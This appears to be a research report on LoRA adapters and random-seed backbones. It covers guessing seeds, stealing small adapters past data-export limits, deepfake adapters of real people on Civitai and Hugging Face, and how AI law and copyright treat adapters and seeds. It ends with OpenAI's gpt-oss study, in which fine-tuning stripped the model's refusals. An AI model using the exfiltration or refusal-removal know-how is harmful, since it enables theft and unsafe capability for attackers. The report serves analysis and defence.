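The table shows how long 1,000 machines would take to try every possible seed. The slower attack assumes that each machine can rebuild and check a whole matrix 100 times a second. The faster one assumes that the attacker knows the first few weights and needs to generate only those, so each machine can make a billion guesses a second.

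| Random seed | Possible values | Rebuilding a matrix for each guess | Checking only the first few weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 4.3 × 10⁹ | 12 hours | less than a second |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 5.8 million years | 7 months |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 10²⁶ years | 10¹⁹ years |

These times apply only if a computer picked the seed at random. Popular choices such as 42 add no secrecy, even if the software stores them in many bits, because attackers will try them first. A date written as eight digits is little better, because a century has about 36,500 dates and one machine making 100 guesses a second could try them all in six minutes. Hazan and colleagues numbered their three seeds consecutively, so someone who had only the first could find the other two by counting. Some software also accepts a 64-bit seed but uses only 32 of the bits.

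A long random seed is hard to guess, but someone who sees some of an ordinary generator's output may still be able to work it out. Ordinary generators are designed to be fast and to pass statistical tests, not to hide the seed. In the toy example, the top-left weight is −0.25. Anyone who knows this weight and the rules can multiply it by 8 and add 8 to get 6, then continue the sequence with 1, 8 and 11 to find the rest of the matrix. They can also work backwards to the seed, 7. Predicting a practical generator takes more output, but not always much more. After seeing 624 complete outputs in a row from the Mersenne Twister, a widely used generator, anyone can predict all the later ones. Cryptographic generators are designed to prevent this, and a developer could use one to build the backbone.

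Even an unguessable seed protects only the backbone, and everything the model learned is in the public files. The ordinary rank-8 MNIST adapter worked just as well after Hazan and colleagues deleted its backbone, so keeping the seed secret would not have stopped anyone from using the adapter. An adapter trained to depend on its seed, like the three-seed one, should be harder to use without that seed.

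Nobody has reported this test for a large language model. Deleting the backbone would probably do more damage in one, because the feed-forward matrices in Hazan and colleagues' language models had no adapters, so nothing would remain of them. But an attacker who had some text could generate a new backbone, keep the public word table and train the adapter further. It is unknown how much of the original training compute this would save.

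Encrypting the adapter protects the learned numbers directly by scrambling the file with a random key, usually of 128 or 256 bits. Good ciphers are designed to keep the contents secret even from attackers who know the method and already have part of the unencrypted file. Someone without the key has no usable matrices, so they can't try the adapter with an empty backbone or train it further.

Encryption also makes it easier to change the secret. If a key leaks before anyone has copied the encrypted file, the developer can encrypt the adapter again with a new key in seconds. If a seed leaks, the developer has to retrain the adapter for a new backbone. In both cases, anyone who already has the old file and the old secret can keep using them. Encryption doesn't control what paying customers do with the adapter either, because their computers have to decrypt it to run it, and they may be able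 to save the decrypted copy.

### Adapters that depict real people

In the arrangements above, the developer wants to protect the model, but some image adapters also create a need to protect the people they depict. An image generator such as Stable Diffusion or Flux can draw a woman in an office, but it probably can't draw a particular teacher. An adapter trained on photographs of the teacher adds that ability, and the user can then ask for pictures of her in any situation, including sexual ones.

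*Deepfakes on Demand*, an Oxford Internet Institute study by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), measured how common such adapters had become. The researchers collected every model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a large site for sharing image models. In an initial check, these models almost always produced realistic pictures of identifiable people. By the end of 2024, the site had 34,439 models with this tag, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times in total, and 80% of them were LoRAs.

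Hawkins and colleagues also labelled a separate sample of Stable Diffusion and Flux models by hand. Of the 2,083 that depicted real people, 96% depicted women. Not everyone in the "Celebrity" collection was famous, and one person had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

The study doesn't show how many sexual images people made. Hawkins and colleagues didn't run any of the models, for ethical reasons, and Civitai doesn't know what users do with a downloaded file. About 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models also had the tag "sexy", but this is only a rough guide to their purpose, since creators had reason to avoid words that might break the site's rules.

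Making one of these adapters takes little effort. Some creators used only 20 photographs, and one online tutorial advertised training in 15 minutes on a GPU with 24 GB of memory. But most users seem to have preferred downloading to training. Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded "Celebrity" models, which averaged about 430 downloads each. Half of those accounts had uploaded one model, and the other half supplied 96% of the collection, including 975 models from a single account.

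People who couldn't find the adapter they wanted could post a request on Civitai's "bounties" page and offer the site's virtual currency to whoever best met it. In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) collected 4,847 requests made between October 2023 and January 2025 and confirmed that 323 were for deepfakes of real people. According to Biometric Update, 86% of the deepfake requests involved LoRAs. An adapter is worth more to such a buyer than a single picture because it can produce any number of pictures.

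Civitai's rules at the time covered the pictures on its pages but not what an adapter could generate. The site banned sexual images of real people, but Hawkins and colleagues found no explicit ban on models that depicted people without their consent. A creator could therefore publish an adapter of an actress with harmless sample pictures, and users could then generate sexual images of her themselves.

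Civitai was stricter about child sexual abuse material. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for producing it, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to make realistic images of minors. This suggests that a site can keep out a type of adapter if it actively looks for it.

### What removal achieved

Civitai changed its policy in the spring of 2025, mostly under pressure from its payment processors. It first stopped people from earning money on content that depicted real people and made that content harder to find (404 Media, *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*). Its card payments still stopped on May 23 (404 Media, *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*). The same month, Civitai banned models of real people altogether, also citing new laws in the US and Europe (404 Media, *Civitai Ban of Real People Content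 Deals Major Blow*). Tensor.Art, a similar site, introduced what it called temporary restrictions on celebrity models (404 Media, *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*).

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people after giving the original uploaders a short grace period. Hundreds of people joined a chat channel to save the files, and some shared a program that copied models from Civitai to Hugging Face in batches. By July, users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the deleted models to Hugging Face, as described in 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

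On Hugging Face, the copies had names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name wouldn't find them. The archivists had built a separate website for finding them, where a visitor could enter a model's old name, old address or SHA-256 hash and get sample pictures and a link to the copy.

Two researchers at the University of Zurich had a spreadsheet with the hash of every deleted model. Hugging Face could also have compared these hashes with the files on its site to find every exact copy, whatever its name. Uploaders could have altered the files to avoid a match, but they would have had to do this thousands of times.

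Hugging Face seems to have relied heavily on reports from outsiders. According to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, journalists sent the company links to adapters for making pornographic images of celebrities in July 2025, and it removed some but not all of them. It didn't ban the accounts that had uploaded the most. Nearly a year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* identified a user with more than a dozen adapters of people in and around politics. Most of the accounts from the previous year still existed, though Hugging Face had removed some or all of their files.

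The filenames showed that the political adapters were all for one base, BigLust, which people mainly use to make pornographic images. Removing BigLust from a site would make all of these adapters harder to use. People who already had it wouldn't be affected, and creators could train new adapters for another base.

Hugging Face has been similarly inconsistent with language models. In October 2026, it took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had advertised for offensive cyberattacks. A month later, Stokel-Walker found another GLM-5.3 model on the site from the same creator, also with its safeguards removed (*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, 2026). Users had to accept conditions before downloading the files.

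The Civitai ban made adapters of real people harder to find. If the archivists saved about 5,000 of the 50,000 adapters, nine in ten hadn't reappeared on Hugging Face by July, though some may have been posted on sites that nobody counted. Even on Civitai, deepfake requests and the responses to them were still available, according to Biometric Update. Nobody has measured whether people made fewer deepfakes as a result of the ban.

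Removing an adapter from a site also doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded. In *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, a study of deepfake pornography depicting European members of parliament, Shultz (2026) makes this argument about takedown rules in general. The rules apply after somebody has made and found an image, while the tools that made it may be on a private computer. A site has the most control before the first download, so checking adapters at upload is more effective than removing them later.

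### Hosting every part

If a company keeps both the base and the adapter on its own computers, users can send requests but can't copy the weights. The company can refuse a request, check the output, close an account or withdraw an adapter from everyone at once. A user who downloads a model can delete any filter that came with it.

The damage a leak can do varies greatly with the part leaked. A stolen adapter is of little use if its base is still secret, but anyone can run it if the base is public. A stolen base works without the company's adapters, and the thief can train new ones. Customers may also be able to imitate the hosted model without stealing anything, by training an adapter on its answers.

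Hosting helps only if the host uses the control it has. Hugging Face runs Spaces, web pages where visitors can try a model without downloading it. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, examined the code of the most popular Spaces that produced images or video. Only 3% checked the output for explicit content, and none checked the request or the uploaded picture. A language model reviewed the code and may have misjudged individual Spaces, but such errors are unlikely to change the overall result.

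Bouchaud and Semenzin also tested nine of the models behind popular image-editing Spaces. They uploaded an AI-generated picture of a person and asked each model, in one plain sentence, to undress her, and seven did. These models need only one photograph and no adapter for the person in it, so removing celebrity adapters would not stop this kind of abuse.

To find out what people wanted from such tools, the researchers set up image-editing Spaces that recorded requests but always returned an error message. They received 1,081 different requests in a week. Of these, 73% were sexual, and most of those asked for the person in the picture to be undressed or otherwise sexualised. Only 3.6% of all requests involved a recognisable person. Most of the other requests included pictures of people who would never have had a "Celebrity" adapter on Civitai, though some may have been AI-generated.

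After the report came out, US Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive. In her letter, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), she cited press reports that the company had called it technically impossible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. She asked whether it had tried, and what had prevented it. A few creators already filter their own Spaces with a standard checking tool. Hugging Face could require such a check on any Space that edits photographs of people, even if it can't build one filter for the whole site.

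### File size and theft

A company that hosts its models also has to stop people from stealing them. One defence is to limit how much data can leave the computers that store the weights. This works because the weights of a large model take up far more space than the text the model normally outputs. But such a limit protects a small adapter much less well.

Suppose a thief can send out 1 GB a day without setting off an alarm:

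| Stolen file | Size | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's weights | 350 GB | 350 days |
| The same weights at 4 bits each | 88 GB | 88 days |
| The largest LottaLoRA network, all weights | 2.3 GB | 2.3 days |
| The same network as an adapter release | 109 MB | 2.6 hours |
| A GPT-3 adapter | 35 MB | 50 minutes |
| A TinyLoRA adapter | 26 bytes | less than a second |

The company has almost a year to notice someone stealing the full GPT-3 weights, or about three months if the thief compresses them first, but less than an hour to notice someone stealing the 35 MB adapter. A stricter limit on outgoing data wouldn't help much, because the server has to send answers to customers. At 3.5 KB each, 10,000 answers contain as much data as the adapter, so the theft would be hard to spot in ordinary traffic.

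Dividing a model into parts can therefore weaken this defence. If the base is public, the thief needs only the adapter. A full fine-tune of a public base is safer because it is larger, but the thief can compress the delta before sending it. With BitDelta, stealing a fine-tune of Llama 2-7B would take a little over a day instead of nearly two weeks. If the backbone is random, a thief who knows the seed doesn't need to send the backbone. A 64-bit seed has at most 20 digits, which an employee could memorise.

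The same limit is more useful if the base is secret. A thief may copy the adapter out in an hour, but can't run it without the base, which would take months to copy out. The company should keep the two apart, so that somebody who gets into the adapters can't also copy the base. If the base is public, the company has to protect the adapter in other ways, such as encrypting it in storage and restricting which employees and programs can read the decrypted file.

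## How laws that regulate weights apply to adapters and seeds

How a law applies to a model released in parts depends on the law's criterion. Laws in the EU, California and New York set thresholds for the amount of computation used in training. A new UK offence depends on what a file was made to do, and copyright depends on what the file contains. A 35 MB adapter can therefore be far below a computation threshold but still meet another law's definition.

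The table covers an ordinary adapter, a full delta, and a LottaLoRA-style release whose developer publishes the seed and the adapter separately. Answers marked "text" follow from a law's wording or from official guidance. Those marked "interpretation" are readings that no court or regulator appears to have confirmed.

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Ordinary adapter | Full delta | Seed and separate adapter |
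|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties of model providers | in force | duties only above one third of the base's training compute (text) | same test (text) | the adapter's trainer is the provider, if the model is large enough (interpretation) |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | SB 53 in force, RAISE from January 1, 2027 | small fine-tuners not covered (interpretation) | same (interpretation) | all the compute is the adapter trainer's (interpretation) |
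| US export rule for model weights | rescinded | no licence needed under it (text) | same (text) | same (text) |
| UK offence on abuse-image generators | enacted, not in force in late August | covered if made for that purpose (text) | same (text) | adapter covered, seed usually not (interpretation) |
| Copyright in training data | two differing rulings, both appealed | a copy if it has memorised a work (interpretation) | same (interpretation) | the adapter may be a copy, the seed is not (interpretation) |

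### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops it and puts it on the market. Providers must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

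The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the Act address when someone who fine-tunes such a model also counts as a provider. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only if the modification uses "more than one-third of the original model's training compute", and the duties then cover only the modification. Many fine-tuners don't know how much compute the original took. According to Freshfields, a law firm, those who can't estimate it should instead use a threshold of a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risks.

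Very few adapters come close to using a third of the base model's training compute. Freezing the base saves at most a third of the arithmetic per token, so an adapter's developer would need about half as many tokens as the base was pretrained on to reach that threshold, or 7.5 trillion for a base trained on 15 trillion. Training an adapter for four hours on one A100 GPU, as in Xu and colleagues' example, uses at most 4.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, which is less than 1/7,000 of even the lower fallback limit.

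A full delta falls under the same test, which measures the training and not the file. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, so it reaches the limit sooner, at a third of the original tokens. Vicuna's training would still have been well below the limit, because its one day on eight GPUs was about 0.14% of the GPU time Meta spent on LLaMA-13B.

The test applies only when someone other than the original provider fine-tunes the model. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, fine-tuning by the original provider always counts as part of the same model, however much compute it takes. A company that publishes a base model and later publishes adapters for it therefore has one model to document.

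This scheme doesn't fit a random backbone, because nobody trained it. The backbone used no training compute, so a third of that is zero and any training at all would exceed the limit. It makes more sense to treat whoever trains the adapter as the developer of the whole model, since a network of random numbers can't write a sentence and so isn't a general-purpose model that someone could modify. The Commission doesn't seem to have considered this case, but there is no other plausible provider, because the person who chose the seed contributed only a number. The adapter's trainer would then have the full set of duties, not just those for a modification.

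These duties apply only if the complete model counts as general-purpose. Training Hazan and colleagues' largest language model took roughly 7 × 10¹⁷ operations, about 150,000 times fewer than the threshold of 10²³. The operations on frozen weights presumably count, because training the adapter requires running the backbone. If so, a backbone of 10 billion random weights with an adapter trained on 2.5 trillion tokens would reach the threshold, even if the adapter took up only a few megabytes.

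If many developers shared one seed as a universal base, each could become a provider once their training passed the threshold. With a pretrained base, one company documents the base, and most adapter developers have no provider duties.

### Whether a seed counts as published weights

The AI Act exempts open-source models from the two documentation duties, but their developers still need a copyright policy and a training-data summary. To qualify, a model must have a free and open-source licence, and its "parameters, including the weights" must be publicly available, along with information on its architecture and use. Models with systemic risks don't qualify.

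A developer who publishes a seed and a complete reconstruction specification probably meets this condition, because anyone can then generate the same numbers, inspect them and change them, which is what publication is meant to allow. One objection is that the developer has published instructions for obtaining the weights, not the weights themselves. That objection becomes serious if the instructions stop working. For example, a release that specified only JAX's default generator would arguably have stopped meeting the condition when JAX changed the numbers that generator produces.

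The developer can avoid the argument by uploading an ordinary copy of the backbone, which would take about 2.3 GB for Hazan and colleagues' largest network. A developer who keeps the seed secret almost certainly doesn't qualify, because the public has only some of the model's parameters.

An open adapter for a closed base raises a similar problem in the rare cases where its developer is a provider. The adapter's weights are public, but only the base's owner can run or study the finished model. The exemption refers to the model's parameters, so publishing only the adapter is a weak basis for omitting the paperwork. One could still argue that it is enough, since the fine-tuner's duties cover only the modification.

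Charging for a model can also end the exemption. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the guidelines exclude licences that require payment for commercial use. They also count collecting personal data in return for access as payment, unless the publisher uses the data strictly for security. This could affect gated models on Hugging Face, where users share personal information before they download. A publisher who turns on access requests to build a mailing list might lose the exemption, even if every request is approved.

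### How California and New York count fine-tuning

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies to much larger models. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law defines a frontier model as one that is designed for general output, can be adapted to many tasks, and was trained on a broad data set using more than 10²⁶ operations. This total includes pretraining and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications".

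A developer therefore can't get below the threshold by putting the last stage of training in a separate file. If a company spends 9 × 10²⁵ operations on pretraining and 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model is covered, even if the company releases the second stage as an adapter.

The law is harder to apply to outsiders. Suppose the clinic trains its appointment adapter on an open-weight model that took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The combined total for the model and adapter is still above the threshold, so the adapted model seems to be a frontier model. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power on the model to meet the threshold. The clinic used almost none, so it is very unlikely to have any duties under the law.

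New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It defines a frontier model in almost the same way as California's law. The definition counts modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. This wording also suggests that the law is about one developer's successive rounds of training rather than adapters made by others.

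The California Assembly's *SB 1047* analysis describes an earlier bill that had a separate category for models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024. Under SB 53, a company that uses 4 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune somebody else's frontier model apparently isn't a frontier developer, even though it may have changed the model considerably. The California Legislature acknowledges in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that more legislation may then be necessary.

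In March 2026, New York also amended its RAISE Act to remove a rule that could have applied to small adapters. The original act covered any model derived from a frontier model by knowledge distillation, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Trans-LoRA and similar methods rely on distillation, so moving an adapter from a frontier model might have produced a covered model at very little cost.

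Both laws are simpler to apply when the backbone is random. Nobody trained the backbone on anything, so it isn't a foundation model and adds no compute. The total includes only the compute used by the adapter's trainer. Reaching the threshold this way would take an enormous project, such as training an adapter on 25 trillion tokens with a backbone of a trillion weights.

### US export controls

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, published a rule written specifically for model weights. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any other country, with exceptions for trusted recipients. The threshold was again 10²⁶ operations. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*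 notes that the rule exempted open-weight models and closed models weaker than the best open ones.

The bureau's reasons for controlling weights fit the seed case well. It explained that an untrained model's outputs are "largely meaningless" and that the trained weights are the valuable part, since architectures are often public or fairly easy to work out. By that reasoning, an adapter trained on a random backbone could be worth controlling even though the backbone itself isn't.

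Whether an adapter for a pretrained base needed a licence would probably have depended on the base. An adapter or delta published for an open-weight model should not have needed one. A private adapter for a controlled closed model is a harder case, because it contains some of the finished model's trained numbers but is useless without the rest. The bureau never enforced the rule and announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it, so nobody had to settle the question.

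A replacement took much longer. The Bureau of Industry and Security sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, but withdrew it in mid-March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The formal rescission came in November, in the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

The November rule controls chips, not weights. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists five more countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, for which most advanced chip exports need a licence. These restrictions can make it harder to pretrain a large base model, but they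 are unlikely to stop anyone from training an ordinary adapter, which may take a few hours on a single GPU. They would affect the developer of a large LottaLoRA model more, because that developer has to run the whole random network throughout a long training run.

The government has also restricted individual models without issuing a general rule. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, including those inside the US. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it turned off both models for all its customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The department lifted the restrictions on June 30 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

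This went further than the 2025 rule in one respect, because that rule placed no new limits on using a model through an API. It also shows that an order's effect on adapters depends on where the base is. An order to switch off a hosted base disables every adapter that runs on it, but would not affect adapters for a base that people have already downloaded. Khawam argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

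A future licensing rule for publishing weights might also conflict with the US Constitution's protection of free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech. A seed with a reconstruction specification is easier to defend as speech than most model files, because it is a page of text that a person can read and explain. The argument is weaker for an adapter, which is a list of numbers that only a computer can use.

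### The UK offence on abuse-image generators

Section 72 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make, possess, supply or offer to supply a generator of child sexual abuse images, regardless of its file size or the compute used to train it. The definition covers anything "made or adapted for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of," such images, including "information in electronic form". The maximum sentence is five years, and the *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* says the offence will apply throughout the UK. The government's online text, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, still marked the section as not in force in late August 2026.

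An adapter trained for the banned purpose clearly falls within the definition, even though it can't produce a picture without its base, because the definition includes the word "facilitating". The same is true of a full delta. The base is probably outside the definition if its developer made it for general use, even though the adapter needs it. Merging the adapter and the base would create a new set of weights adapted for the banned purpose.

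A seed for an ordinary random backbone should also fall outside the definition, because the numbers it generates have no particular use. That could change if someone supplied the seed to complete a model they knew was for making abuse images.

Many people who handle adapters don't know what the files do. The Act gives a defence to people who can prove that they neither knew nor had reason to suspect what they had. A hosting site doesn't commit the offence if it didn't know what a user had uploaded and removed the file promptly after finding out. An uninformative file name may therefore protect the site at first, but probably not after the site receives a credible report or learns that the file's hash matches that of a known file.

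The Act contains a related offence, *Purported intimate image generators*, which covers anyone who makes, adapts or supplies a thing "for use as a generator" of sexual images of people made without their consent. It is less certain whether this applies to an adapter that depicts a celebrity, because a prosecutor would have to show that the adapter was for making intimate images and not just any picture of that person. This would be harder if the adapter's sample pictures were harmless, and easier if its creator had trained it for a base model that people mainly use to make pornography.

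### Who owns a seed or a set of weights

A developer can license a part of a model only if the law protects that part, and some parts may not be protected. Copyright covers original work that reflects an author's creative choices, so it doesn't cover a seed such as 42 or a longer number that a computer picked at random.

The case for copyright in the random weights is hardly stronger. A developer chooses the distribution and the generator, but those are technical settings, and the software produces the numbers. UK law gives copyright in some computer-generated works to whoever made the arrangements for creating them, but it is doubtful that this covers a matrix of random numbers, which would still have to count as an original work of some kind.

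Whether copyright protects trained weights is a harder question, and no court appears to have decided it. The developer can be creative in selecting the data, designing the network and judging the results. But an optimisation procedure sets the numbers, and the developer usually couldn't say why any one of them has the value it has. Meta sent takedown notices over LLaMA on the assumption that it had rights in the weights, but they didn't lead to a ruling. Adapters and full deltas raise the same question as complete models, since training produces their numbers in the same way.

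Other kinds of protection don't depend on originality. Trade secret law can protect a private adapter, or a secret seed that has commercial value, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Publishing the adapter or seed ends that protection. A licence can work as a contract, but then it binds only the people who agreed to it, not someone who gets the file from a third party.

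Copyright can protect the text of a reconstruction specification and the code of a generator. It doesn't protect the method they describe, so anyone can write a new program that produces the same numbers. A LottaLoRA developer therefore has nothing to enforce over the seed once it is public, and should rely on the adapter's terms for legal control over a release.

### Whether weights contain copies of the training data

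In November 2025, courts in London and Munich ruled on whether a model can itself be a copy of the works used to train it. In London, the photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. In Munich, GEMA, a German organisation that collects royalties for songwriters, had sued OpenAI.

Getty argued that if Stability had trained Stable Diffusion in the UK, it would have infringed copyright there, so bringing the finished weights into the country should count as importing an "infringing copy". The High Court accepted that an intangible file can be an "article" under the relevant law (Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*). It rejected the rest of the argument because an infringing copy has to be a copy. On the evidence, the weights had never contained or stored Getty's pictures (Adde, 2026,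 *Getty Images v Stability AI*).

The Munich court reached the opposite result on different facts. OpenAI's models could reproduce song lyrics when prompted, and the court concluded that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in the models (Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*). It held that this memorisation was itself an act of reproduction, separate from the copy the user received. The German exception for text and data mining covered preparing the training data but not training the model, according to *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025).

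The rulings conflict less than they appear to. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, Getty never claimed that Stable Diffusion stored its photographs. GEMA's case, however, depended on storage. A UK court could still find that another model contains copies.

Neither ruling is final. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, and OpenAI's case has gone to the Higher Regional Court in Munich. Some lawyers have criticised the German court's reasoning. Wyczik's *Lost in (incidental) memorization* argues that the court mistook a side effect of training for copying and stretched the meaning of reproduction. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* found parts of the judgment helpful and others unconvincing.

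Courts can sometimes avoid the question by looking only at a model's output. An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable for Gemini responses that infringe copyright (Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*). If the judges agree, a rights holder who can show copied output may not need to prove where the model stored the text.

An adapter could be at greater legal risk than its base model under either ruling. Stable Diffusion was trained on an enormous collection of images, which left it little room to memorise most of them. A style adapter may be trained repeatedly on just 20 pictures by one artist, and it can be 34 MB. If it reproduces one of those pictures, a court might well decide that it stores a copy. The uploader could object that the adapter produces nothing without its base, but a compressed file can contain a copy even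 though it needs a program to open it.

TinyLoRA's 26 bytes, however, have room for about 26 letters, so they can't contain a song. They might still cause the base model to recite lyrics it had already memorised, but the stored copy would then be in the base model, and the adapter would only make it easier to extract.

If the backbone is random, any memorised text must be in the trained parts, including the adapter. The seed is fixed before training and doesn't depend on the training data. Even if the Court of Appeal accepts Getty's argument about how a model was made, the seed should not count as an infringing copy, because no pictures were used to generate the backbone.

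Under Getty's argument, it would also matter where a company keeps the weights. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that users in the UK import the weights only if they download them, while a web service can run on servers abroad. A company could then offer UK users a hosted version of a model it couldn't lawfully distribute there. Splitting the model wouldn't give the same protection, because the downloaded adapter would contain what the model learned from the pictures.

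### Dividing a work into parts that look random

Someone who wants to get around these rules might split a file into parts that don't resemble the original. For example, computers store the letter A as the bits 01000001. Combining these with the random bits 10110110 using XOR, the operation OpenAssistant used, gives 11110111. Anyone with both the random bits and the result can recover the A, but neither reveals anything alone, because any other letter would give the same result with different random bits. The Owner-Free File System, a file-sharing network of the 2000s, stored files this way, and its supporters argued that nobody could own blocks of noise.

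The usual answer is that a file's legal status depends on where it came from and what people do with it, as well as on its bits. Matthew Skala, a computer scientist, called this the "colour" of bits in a 2004 essay. Making a noisy file from a work and publishing what others need to rebuild the work is no different from posting an encrypted film next to its key. In the same way, a company that sends scrambled weights abroad one day and the random bits needed to unscramble them the next has exported the weights. The Munich court's approach supports this view, because it was enough that the lyrics could be recovered from the model.

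The best reply is that the random bits existed before anyone combined them with the letter, and they can be half of any number of other files. If they are a copy of this work, they are also a copy of every other work anyone combines them with, which is absurd. A court also can't tell which half came first by examining them, since both look equally random. Someone who hosts only one half may have no way of knowing that it is part of anything.

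This reply protects people who innocently hold one part, and it is a good reason to make their liability depend on knowledge, as the UK offence does for hosting sites. It doesn't help someone who split the model and published both parts, or who published one and told people where to find the other. That publisher's position looks weak, though no court appears to have ruled on a model split this way.

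LottaLoRA divides a model differently. Its backbone resembles the random bits because it doesn't depend on the data and can work with any number of adapters. But the adapter contains what the model learned in training, so it isn't noise, and on MNIST it could work without a backbone. Publishing the seed separately therefore shouldn't change how the law treats the adapter.

SeedLM's seeds are different because they encode an existing model's trained weights. If copyright protects those weights, it should cover the list of seeds too.

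## Deciding what to release

The law leaves most release decisions to the publisher, especially for small adapters and seeds. Before releasing anything, a publisher needs to know what they won't be able to take back and what the release would let people do that they can't already do with public files. The answers differ for a trained base model, an adapter, and a seed meant for many developers to share.

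### A base model and the adapters others will train

A developer who publishes a base model can't withdraw the copies, and people can keep training new adapters for the model. Its safety training gives limited protection, because it is stored in the same weights as everything else and further training can change it. The developer therefore has to assess the base model together with the adapters other people could make, including people who want to cause harm.

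Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tried to answer two questions, which it describes in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. For biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

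In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with machine-learning skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars who could not train such a model from scratch. They played the attacker themselves. They trained the model to stop refusing, then used OpenAI's best methods to train it further on biology or cybersecurity tasks. They kept the resulting models private.

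Fine-tuning easily removed almost all of the model's refusals of unsafe requests without reducing its general ability. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the fine-tuned model scored above the baseline for human experts. The original model scored zero because it refused to answer, so a developer who tested only the release version would have missed this ability.

The training improved the model less in other respects. In biology, the fine-tuned model beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one internal test and did worse on the others. On tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. In cybersecurity, the improvement was within the margin of error, and every model scored zero on simulated networks unless it received hints. OpenAI had already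 judged o3 below "High", and its Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b was also below that level, even after fine-tuning.

On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune those rival models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do and overstated what gpt-oss added. But they could also have made gpt-oss look safer than it was, because their training data was small, their tools were simple, and real attackers have years to find better methods. OpenAI was also judging its own product, although it asked outside groups for comments.

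The results also date from August 2025, so a developer who publishes a base model today has to repeat the tests with current training methods and compare the results with current open models. The developer should assume a capable attacker, even if few people have a million dollars to spend, because once one group has paid for the training, it may be able to share the result as an adapter, a small file that everyone else only needs to download.

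### Marginal and absolute risk

OpenAI's second question is a test of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what people can already do. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, used this idea in a report on open-weight models. The agency compared their risks with those of closed models and other existing technology, and found too little evidence to justify restrictions at the time. It recommended that the government keep collecting evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew.

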